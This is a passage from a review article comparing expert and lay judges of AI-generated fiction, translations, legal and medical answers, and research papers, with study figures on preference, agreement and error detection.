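The same writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own excerpts. (A later section discusses whether they had a stake in the result.) The lay judges were 516 general readers from Prolific, all college-educated and born in the United States or Britain. In each comparison, a reader saw two excerpts without being told their sources and picked the better written one. For a separate question about style, the reader also saw the real author's passage and picked the excerpt closer to it in voice. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded general readers who rushed or used AI to write their reasons.

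Three experts and about 20 general readers judged every pair on each question. That makes 10,920 judgements, of which experts supplied 1,440.

| AI text | Question | Experts: odds ratio for AI | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio for AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
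| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio below 1 means that readers favoured the human excerpts, and one above 1 means that they favoured the AI's. The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. The statistical model enters each comparison twice, once for each excerpt, and divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Experts chose the fine-tuned excerpts on quality 58% of the time, which is odds of about 1.37 to 1, and 1.37 squared is roughly the reported 1.87. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret. (Those for prompted text are averages over the three models.)

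With prompted text, the two groups gave opposite verdicts on quality and also ranked the models differently. Experts picked Claude's excerpts over the human ones 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time each. General readers picked GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. A developer who relied on general readers would therefore have thought GPT-4o about as good a writer as Claude, although the experts put it well behind Claude and level with Gemini. These rankings are rough because each model appeared in only 50 pairs.

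Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the AI, and the experts much further, but it did not close the gap between them. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers had suggested that the groups converged after fine-tuning. The latest version has over four times as many general readers as the researchers had planned, and it finds that the remaining difference on quality, 58% against 70%, is highly significant.

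A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), shows how the smaller sample could mislead. The judges were 28 writers and 131 lay readers, and a majority vote within each group decided each pair. For prompted text, the expert majority preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay majority did so in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, 62.2% of the expert verdicts and 68.9% of the lay ones favored the AI. That gap was not statistically significant, but with 90 pairs a test would detect a true gap of that size only about one time in six. The abstract's claim that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing" is too strong for prompted text, because the human excerpt won 52.7% of the lay verdicts on style. The writers, the number of pairs and the experts' agreement figures match those of the larger study, so the follow-up is apparently a second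 analysis of much the same evidence and should not count as a replication. It mainly adds a close reading of the judges' reasons.

### What each group rewarded

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and often called it moving or beautiful without saying why. Experts wrote longer justifications (126 words on average, against 79) and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and whether an image served the theme. One expert praised an excerpt for its idiosyncratic narrative voice, while a lay judge found it hard to grasp and had to reread it. David Foster Wallace was famous for long sentences, but another lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were unbearably long.

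The wording of the question may have encouraged this. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to judge quality by coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and defined fluency as natural and smooth writing. A general reader who rewarded smoothness was therefore following the instructions. A question about originality might have produced a different split.

The larger study also tried to measure what the experts disliked. The researchers ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the comparisons with prompted text, an excerpt that scored 0.1 had a 69% chance of winning an expert's vote on quality, while one that scored 0.9 had a 31% chance. For general readers, the chance rose slightly, from 44% at 0.1 to 56% at 0.9. The features that Pangram associates with AI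 writing didn't hurt a text with general readers, and may have helped it.

Clichés were one such feature. The researchers had a language model list the clichés in each excerpt, then two of them independently checked the list and kept only the phrases both considered clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words in those phrases. It correlated at 0.60 with Pangram's score and accounted for 16.4% of the score's effect on experts' choices when the AI text was prompted. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports the idea that fine-tuning won the experts over partly by removing clichés. But even with two more features in the analysis, about three-quarters of the effect remained unexplained.

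The fine-tuned excerpts had another advantage because GPT-4o corrected their grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies before any judge saw them. The 58% and 70% therefore reflect judgments of the fine-tuned model's prose after this edit had removed the faults readers notice most easily.

Smooth prose can sway experts too. A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them which of their preferred excerpts an AI had written. One worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over something more distinctive.

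### Explaining conflicting verdicts by type of reader

Other researchers had already noticed that studies of AI fiction reached different conclusions depending on who judged it. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and tried to explain the differences by what readers value. In one dataset, business students favoured film synopses by a small language model over those by ordinary writers 58% of the time. Literature students favoured AI stories 23% of the time. Literary critics favoured GPT-4's synopses over the novelist Patricio Pron's 13% of the time, and experts who compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* favoured the AI only 2% of the time.

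For each reader, Marco and colleagues took pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently and trained a simple statistical model to predict the preferred text from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and swings in emotional tone. They recorded which features each model relied on most, then sorted the readers into two clusters by these features, without using any information about expertise. One cluster contained mostly lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence structure, richness of vocabulary and ease of reading. The other contained mostly experts, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of mood.

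This fits the reasons that judges gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon, but the design can't show that the readers caused the difference, because each dataset had its own readers and texts. The critics compared GPT-4 with an accomplished novelist, while the business students compared a much weaker model with ordinary writers, so the critics might have preferred the human writing even with lay tastes. The texts could also affect the clusters, because a feature that hardly varies within a dataset can't predict anyone's choice there. The literature students provide somewhat better evidence, although there were only ten of them. They all judged stories from one set but were divided between the two clusters, and differences between datasets can't explain that split. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues remains the stronger evidence for an effect of reader type, because both groups judged the same pairs.

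### Claims that machine translation had matched humans

Translation researchers faced a similar problem several years earlier. They had long paid crowdworkers to rate machine translations, and early checks supported the practice. According to the review in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), a 2009 study found that bilingual crowdworkers' combined ratings were "very similar" to experts' ratings. A 2017 study concluded that, with proper quality control, crowdworkers could evaluate systems from 2012 without expert help. The experts in these comparisons were computational linguists who built translation systems and may not have been skilled translators.

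In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese–English system had reached parity with professional human translators on news articles. Bilingual crowdworkers had rated single sentences on a 100-point scale, and the average scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly, which was the paper's definition of parity.

Läubli and colleagues tested the claim on the same translations, using professional translators with at least three years' experience. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the two English versions and chose the one in better English. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles.

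| Question | Unit | Human translation preferred, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| English only | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| English only | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The professional translators, like the crowdworkers, had no significant preference between the human and machine versions when judging the meaning of isolated sentences, so expertise alone did not change the verdict. When the same translators judged whole articles, they significantly favoured the human version. In one article about a new app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Even an expert cannot notice this inconsistency when reading only one of those sentences.

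The translators who did not see the Chinese text judged the machine translation more harshly, which surprised Läubli and colleagues because fluency was supposed to be its strength. They suggest that the translators who judged meaning, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more forgiving of a translation that stuck closely to the Chinese wording. If so, their knowledge of Chinese, which they needed to judge meaning, also made them more lenient.

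Toral and colleagues re-examined the parity claim at the same time, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). They stressed the importance of expert translators and pointed out that some of the "Chinese" test articles had originally been written in English, so the supposed human translation was the original text.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors, and the resulting ranking of systems differed from the one from crowd ratings. The professionals differed from the crowd in method as well as expertise. Finding and classifying each error requires closer reading than giving an overall score, so lay judges might achieve some of the same improvement with a better procedure.

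Karpinska and colleagues, in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), found that English teachers' ratings distinguished human-written stories from machine-generated ones, but Mechanical Turk workers' ratings did not. The workers did better when they saw both kinds of story side by side. Clark and colleagues, in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), found that untrained judges could not distinguish human writing from text by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and that brief training helped little.

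Some of the faults in the outputs these studies examined are probably rarer now. The system that Läubli and colleagues tested translated one sentence at a time, so it could not keep names consistent across an article. Current language models can process a whole article at once. This removes one of the clues the professionals used to identify the better translation, and judgments of single sentences now reveal even less about the differences that remain.

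### Fluency and the cases where the groups agreed

The usual explanation is that lay judges rely on surface faults, such as bad grammar or sentences that make no sense. As systems improve, those faults disappear first, and the ones that remain take training to see. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, gives an example from counselling. Therapists often reflect a client's words back, for instance by saying that she sounds upset because someone invaded her privacy. A team led by Zixiu Wu and Simone Balloccu had therapists and lay people judge such reflections written by GPT-2 and the more capable GPT-3. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.74 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for GPT-3.

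Reiter concludes that lay evaluation becomes less useful as models improve. But the lay–expert correlation could also have dropped because GPT-3's reflections were mostly acceptable and differed little in quality. The ratings of any two groups would then correlate less well, even if the lay people were as perceptive as before. Comparing the lay–expert correlation with the correlation between two halves of the therapist group would help separate these explanations.

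If lay judges rely on surface faults, they should agree with experts when those faults are obvious. GPT-2's reflections and the machine translations of 2012 fit that prediction. Reiter also recalls a 2009 evaluation of computer-written weather forecasts in which lay people and experts gave broadly similar results. They may have agreed because text generators were cruder then and their faults were obvious, but the evaluation can't separate that explanation from familiarity with the material, since most people have read many forecasts and know what they want from one.

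The fine-tuned fiction was as polished as any prose in these studies, yet experts and general readers both preferred it to the human excerpts. That would be surprising if more polished prose always drove the two groups apart. The results make more sense if the gap depends on which faults remain. Both groups reject crude text, but only the experts reject fluent text with clichés and a generic voice. Once fine-tuning removes much of what the experts disliked, their verdict moves back towards the public's. If so, disagreement is greatest for text of intermediate quality and may shrink as systems improve further, contrary to Reiter's expectation. The evidence that fine-tuning narrows the gap comes from one model and short excerpts, and a 12-point gap on quality remained.

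Failing to notice faults also can't fully explain general readers' preferences in fiction. They chose prompted AI text 57% of the time, and merely overlooking its clichés would give them no reason to prefer it to text with fewer, so they apparently liked something about it.

### Whose taste counts

For fiction, the general readers were arguably the right judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues designed their study to inform copyright disputes. When American courts decide whether copying a book was fair use, they consider, among other factors, the effect on the market for that book. To assess whether AI imitations could take sales from a novelist, a court needs to know what book buyers like, and the researchers consider college-educated general readers broadly representative of book buyers. A publisher who relied only on the 28 writers' judgments might have concluded that prompted AI text was no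 commercial threat.

Later evidence from the public weakly supports the same conclusion. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI are not a random sample of readers, and choosing between short passages blind is quite different from buying a book. Buyers usually know the author's name, and some may avoid a novel if they learn an AI wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their blind design can't show whether the preference would persist if readers knew which passages were AI-written.

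The argument from taste applies to only part of the evidence. It does not apply to translation, where a reader may enjoy an article about "Twitter Move Car" but has been misinformed about the app, or to whether a therapist's reflection contradicts what the client said. Style is an intermediate case, because the readers had the author's own passage to compare with. When the AI was prompted rather than fine-tuned, general readers chose its text as the closer imitation 51% of the time and experts 29%, which looks more like a failure to notice differences than a difference in taste. After fine-tuning, general readers chose the AI's imitation 80% of the time, close to the experts' 74%, so they could evidently recognise a likeness when the contrast was large enough.

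General readers also disagreed a great deal among themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| AI text | Question | Kappa, experts | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 |

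A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same excerpt from a pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the diversity of public taste. It would be a sign of poor judging if the lay readers were trying to detect the same property as the experts. Marco and colleagues argue more generally that averaging ratings assumes a shared standard of good writing and treats every departure from it as noise, whereas readers may value different things.

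If that is right, a majority vote is a poor summary of lay opinion, for the same reason as with ratings of offensiveness. The claim that "general readers prefer AI writing" also needs care, since they chose the human excerpt 43% of the time when judging the quality of prompted text. By a rough calculation from the kappa, the share of readers who would choose the AI excerpt varied across pairs by about 14 points either side of 57%, so many pairs divided readers almost evenly.

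High agreement among the experts doesn't prove that they perceive quality better, either. MFA programmes teach many of the same standards, and people taught to dislike the same things will agree about them whether or not other readers should care. Experts also don't always agree so well. The professional translators in the study by Läubli and colleagues had kappas between 0.13 and 0.32, and nobody took this as evidence that they lacked skill in translation.

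Some of the disagreement among lay judges probably comes from the other outputs they see, rather than from taste or simple carelessness. In the counselling study, people rated real therapists' reflections more harshly when they appeared among GPT-3's outputs than when the same reflections appeared among GPT-2's. Reiter reports that the effect was considerably stronger in lay people than in therapists. One lay participant marked a therapist's reflection as coherent in the GPT-2 experiment and the same reflection as incoherent in the GPT-3 experiment, which a stable personal standard can't explain.

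Kappa measures only whether different people made the same choices, so it can't distinguish diverse tastes from unstable ones. To tell them apart, a researcher could have the same readers judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the same surrounding texts. Readers with settled but unusual tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while readers who were guessing would repeat only about half of them.

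## Medicine, law and science: what lay judges miss

Whether a fence needs planning permission depends on the law, not on the taste of the person asking. Lay judges can be wrong about questions like this, and a clear, reassuring answer may mislead them.

### Checking one legal answer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 questions about British law to GPT-4o and to lawyers. In one, a homeowner is halfway through building a metal fence. The neighbour dislikes the colour, and the council has refused planning permission and insists on plain timber. GPT-4o replied that the refusal meant the fence broke local regulations. It cited sections 106 and 14, named two planning Acts from 1990 as the source of the council's power, and advised the homeowner to comply to avoid a fine. The lawyer replied that the fence needs no planning permission if it meets the conditions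 in a 2015 order, which limit its height but not its material or colour. Further limits may apply in a conservation area or national park, or if the house is a listed building.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check either answer for accuracy, so the lawyer's reply is one specialist's opinion, not a verified answer. It still shows what someone judging the chatbot's answer has to do.

The judge first has to recognise the claims. Some are easy to spot, such as the section numbers and the threat of a fine. The most important claim, that the fence needs permission, has no sentence of its own. The homeowner had assumed it too, so a lay judge will probably miss it.

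The judge also has to know which claims matter. If the fence needs no permission, the refusal matters much less and the advice to comply may be bad. A lay judge who doesn't know this could spend the available time checking the size of the fines.

Looking up the claims can also mislead. A lay judge who searches for section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 will find that it exists and concerns planning, and may be satisfied. But it deals with planning obligations, such as a developer's promise to build affordable homes in return for permission. A planning lawyer would find it an odd basis for a rule about the colour of a fence. The chatbot's answer doesn't mention the 2015 order, so looking up the sections it cites won't lead the judge to that order.

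The last task is to notice what is missing. The chatbot mentioned conservation areas but did not ask whether the property was in one, and it gave no height limit. Neither the chatbot nor the lawyer mentioned the homeowner's right to appeal against the refusal, so a judge who used the lawyer's reply as the reference would miss that omission.

A judge who fails at any of these steps may approve a bad answer. If a lay judge succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, the judge completes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A perfect search engine would raise this to 51% (0.8³), because it would prevent failures only at the lookup step.

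### How people check in practice

Many people nevertheless look things up. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied Reddit users who had asked chatbots for legal advice. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users before acting. Others acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

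Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, where an amendment had changed when courts must enforce a contract. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. All three had trouble with the changes in the law, and Meta AI often applied the old rules. A user who compared chatbots could therefore find them agreeing, with high confidence, on a rule that no longer applied.

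Specialists can also be fooled at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI systems on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The expert jury's first impression was that the judgments looked valid, but every system scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The experts' advantage came from checking the provisions, so an expert who only has time to skim may lose much of it.

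### Skilled non-experts with web access

The best-known measurement of the knowledge gap between experts and non-experts comes from *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts held or were studying for a PhD in the question's field. The non-experts had similar training in a different field and were not ordinary crowdworkers. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

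The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts answered 34% correctly. With four options, random guessing would give 25%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

This gap is partly due to how Rein and colleagues chose the questions. They asked specialists to write questions that other specialists could answer and outsiders could not, even with a search engine, and paid bonuses for succeeding. Experts in the same field tested each question and suggested revisions, and three non-experts then attempted it. The hardest subset, Diamond, has 198 questions that the experts had generally answered correctly and most of the non-experts had got wrong. Human scores on Diamond exaggerate the gap, because the same people's answers decided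 which questions went in. The 34% on the wider set is a fairer figure, but it still comes from questions written to defeat outsiders, so we can't use it to estimate how often a lay judge would be wrong about the questions patients or tenants usually ask.

Judging an answer is also different from answering the question. An AI system's explanation might make judging easier by giving a non-expert something to check, but it may also persuade them that a wrong answer is right.

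GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. Frontier models now score far above both the experts and the non-experts who were tested on it. When a model and a single specialist disagree on such a question, the specialist may well be wrong.

### Studies of preference and trust

In many comparisons of AI and professional advice, lay people say which answer they like, trust or would act on. These comparisons can be useful to someone designing a service, but they don't measure whether anyone noticed an error.

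The fence answer comes from a study by Schneiders and colleagues, who asked people on Prolific to rate from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of legal advice. The 50 participants who didn't know who had written the advice gave GPT-4o an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group of 78 also rated GPT-4o higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. When another 50 people saw the source of each answer, the difference was no longer significant (7.42 to 7.30).

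GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, against 170) but scored as harder to read on a standard formula, so ease of reading can't explain the preference for them. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%.

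Studies of replies to patients' messages have found similar results. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction averaged 3.96 with AI replies and 3.05 with clinicians' replies. The AI replies were nearly six times as long, and among the clinicians' replies, longer ones got higher ratings. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the study included only 59 messages, six clinicians and 30 lay people. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 people and found a smaller preference for AI replies, 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but telling respondents that an AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction with it.

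The replies people like may also be accurate. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a medical panel found a chatbot comparable to physicians in the accuracy and safety of its explanations to cancer patients. But the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* cites a study in which replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Training a model on lay approval can therefore raise approval without raising correctness.

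### When physicians and lay people see the same answers

Finding out what lay judges miss requires comparing their ratings with a reference judgement of the same answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did this with 150 questions from an online medical forum. GPT-3, an early language model, answered each question, and four physicians said whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Based on the physicians' ratings, Shekar and colleagues classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy.

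In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing the source. The pool contained 30 answers from each type of AI and 30 from doctors on the forum.

| Source of the answer | Lay people who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
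| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Lay people rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They rejected doctors' answers more often than either. The doctors had written some of their replies hastily, with typing errors and unfinished sentences, and lay people found them harder to understand.

It would be wrong to conclude that lay people missed 87% of the errors. Under the scoring system, an answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Some of the answers in this group may therefore have been incomplete or debatable, and a lay person who called one valid had not necessarily overlooked a mistake. The physicians' standard was also uncertain. Those who knew which answers came from an AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know found no significant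 difference. (A later section looks at expert bias, and at how far specialists such as psychiatrists disagree with one another.)

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the same 30 patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and sense of urgency, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

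The two groups answered different questions, so this result doesn't show that lay people miss medical quality. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three answers can differ in completeness and still be equally easy to follow. Afolabi and colleagues had also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness. There were also few gross errors to miss, since the physicians reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model. Asking both groups whether each answer was accurate would have been a better test.

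### Studies that measured error detection

*But it sounded confident* examined that question with 115 users, who read accurate and inaccurate chatbot advice about common complaints. They did much better than Shekar and colleagues' participants. In the inaccurate scenario they recognised most often, 76.5% disagreed that the advice was accurate. For inaccurate advice about a rash, 58.3% disagreed and 21.7% agreed.

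They did less well with inaccurate advice about chest pain, which 41.7% rejected and 27.0% accepted, while the rest were neutral. Users also rejected some good advice. For example, 29.6% rejected an accurate answer about a child's high fever. Rejection rates for bad advice were higher in this study than the 13% in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, probably in large part because flatly wrong advice is easier to reject than advice that four physicians consider doubtful.

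Even people with some training can agree on which answer is better but disagree on which answers contain false information. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha for this preference was .943. When they marked which answers contained false information, alpha was only .486.

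| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers marked as containing errors | Physician answers marked as containing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

If the expert was right, the others missed errors by physicians as well as by the chatbot. The advanced evaluator marked fewer of the chatbot's answers than the beginner did, but with only one person at each level, this could reflect how strict each person was. Any of the three evaluators would have been adequate for choosing between ChatGPT and the physicians, but the choice of evaluator would have mattered a great deal for deciding which answers were safe to send to a patient.

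### The standards that experts and lay users set

Lay judges may also miss errors because they are looking for something else. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts and ten lay users to write their own criteria for judging AI answers. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed mathematics teachers, and the lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria after reading a request to the AI, then revised them after seeing three models' answers.

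One request was for advice on breakfast cereal. A dietitian wanted the AI to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An answer could list all of this and still recommend a cereal that was half sugar.

For advice on weight loss, a dietitian ruled out specific diets such as keto and intermittent fasting, while a lay user asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. For a response to a pupil's algebra mistake, a teacher wanted the AI to point out that the pupil had divided instead of subtracting. A lay user wrote that the AI should tell the pupil if anything was wrong and ask questions to re-teach the material. The lay user's criterion is sensible, but judges need to be able to find the mistake themselves to apply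 it.

Experts wrote many of their specialist criteria before they saw any answers, so they could notice when an answer left something out. This is hard for a judge whose idea of a complete answer comes from the answer itself. After reading the AI's answers, all the participants moved towards criteria about features the answers already contained.

Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost, which are real merits that an expert may overlook. A diet that the patient can't afford or understand won't help, however well it follows the guidelines. Szymanski and colleagues analysed what the criteria contained but not how well they picked out good answers, so their study doesn't show whether the experts' thresholds were right. For example, one dietitian's rule for a patient with Crohn's disease was to drink half an ounce of fluid per pound of body weight, which is precise but could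 still be wrong for a particular patient.

### When only the original authors can judge

A survey cited in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that only 28% of studies that used people to evaluate generated text used domain experts. The paper's own judges were unusually expert, because they were researchers assessing AI answers about their own publications. For original research, even other specialists may know too little about the exact question.

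In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then acted as conference reviewers and gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

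The original authors were harder to find than ordinary conference reviewers, but they had spent months on their questions and knew which approaches looked promising and which evidence would settle the matter. Conference reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

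The authors' knowledge helped most in deciding which faults mattered. The agents had also sought reviews from AI tools, which raised many of the same objections as the authors. For example, an author and an AI reviewer both objected that one agent had tried a few methods, failed, and then drawn conclusions about all such methods. But the AI reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They added caveats to their papers when they should have changed the research. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, so it is unclear whether they could recognise good work or would have rejected anything.

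Grading each paper took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, so they weren't outside judges. The low scores and the specific faults they named make it unlikely that bias reversed the verdicts, and a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Bias would be a more serious problem with a borderline paper, and there may be no other qualified graders for a question this narrow.

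### Where a lay judge can do as well

Both of the agents' papers ran onto a tenth page, over the conference's nine-page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without review. A lay judge with the submission rules could have reached the same verdict as the authors by counting pages, but would have learned nothing about the research.

Some tasks allow a similar check on the substance. If an agent's job is to make a program run faster, a timer and tests can show whether it succeeded, and a lay judge can read the result as well as an engineer can. Kirgis and colleagues list many evaluations of AI research skills that software scores in this way. Experts are still needed to design the tests, but not to judge each output. But the method only works for goals that someone can specify in advance, which excludes most of what the original authors had to assess.

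Sources can be enough for a lay judge when the question is whether an answer matches a document. A lay judge who has the 2015 planning order open at the right paragraph can check a height limit as reliably as a lawyer. Kutlu and colleagues studied web searches on general-knowledge topics, and the crowd ranked the search systems almost exactly as the official assessors did, without specialist help.

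A clear checklist can do even more, because it tells the judge which claims to look for, which ones matter and what should not be missing. Anyone with a cereal box can apply the dietitian's limit on added sugar. For the fence, a lawyer might write three questions: does the answer say that some fences need no permission, does it give the height limit, and does it ask about conservation areas and listed buildings? A lay judge would then give GPT-4o's answer a low mark for much the same reasons as the lawyer. (A later section covers studies that use expert-written checklists in this way.)

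A checklist covers only the mistakes its author expected. If a chatbot got every point on the checklist right but gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, a lay judge using the checklist would give it full marks. A planning lawyer would probably notice the wrong deadline even if the checklist didn't mention it.

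## Where experts disagree or are biased

Most studies so far have treated experts' verdicts as the reference and counted lay judges' departures from them as errors. That is fair only if other experts would reach much the same verdicts on the same material, and if nothing except the quality of the output influenced them. Experts should agree when they can look up the answer, as planning lawyers can with the deadline for an appeal, but a psychiatrist judging whether a chatbot answered a suicidal user well has nothing comparable to look up.

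### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested the first condition. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, heavy drinking and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for 360 responses in total. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

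The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, rather than from differences between raters or from error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
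| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues measured how much the psychiatrists disagreed on each topic by how far their three ratings lay from the average. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 would score 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would score 0.67. Responses about suicidal thoughts scored 0.598 and those about self-harm 0.566, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Hallucinations scored slightly higher than suicidal thoughts, at 0.602, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

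### What the interviews found

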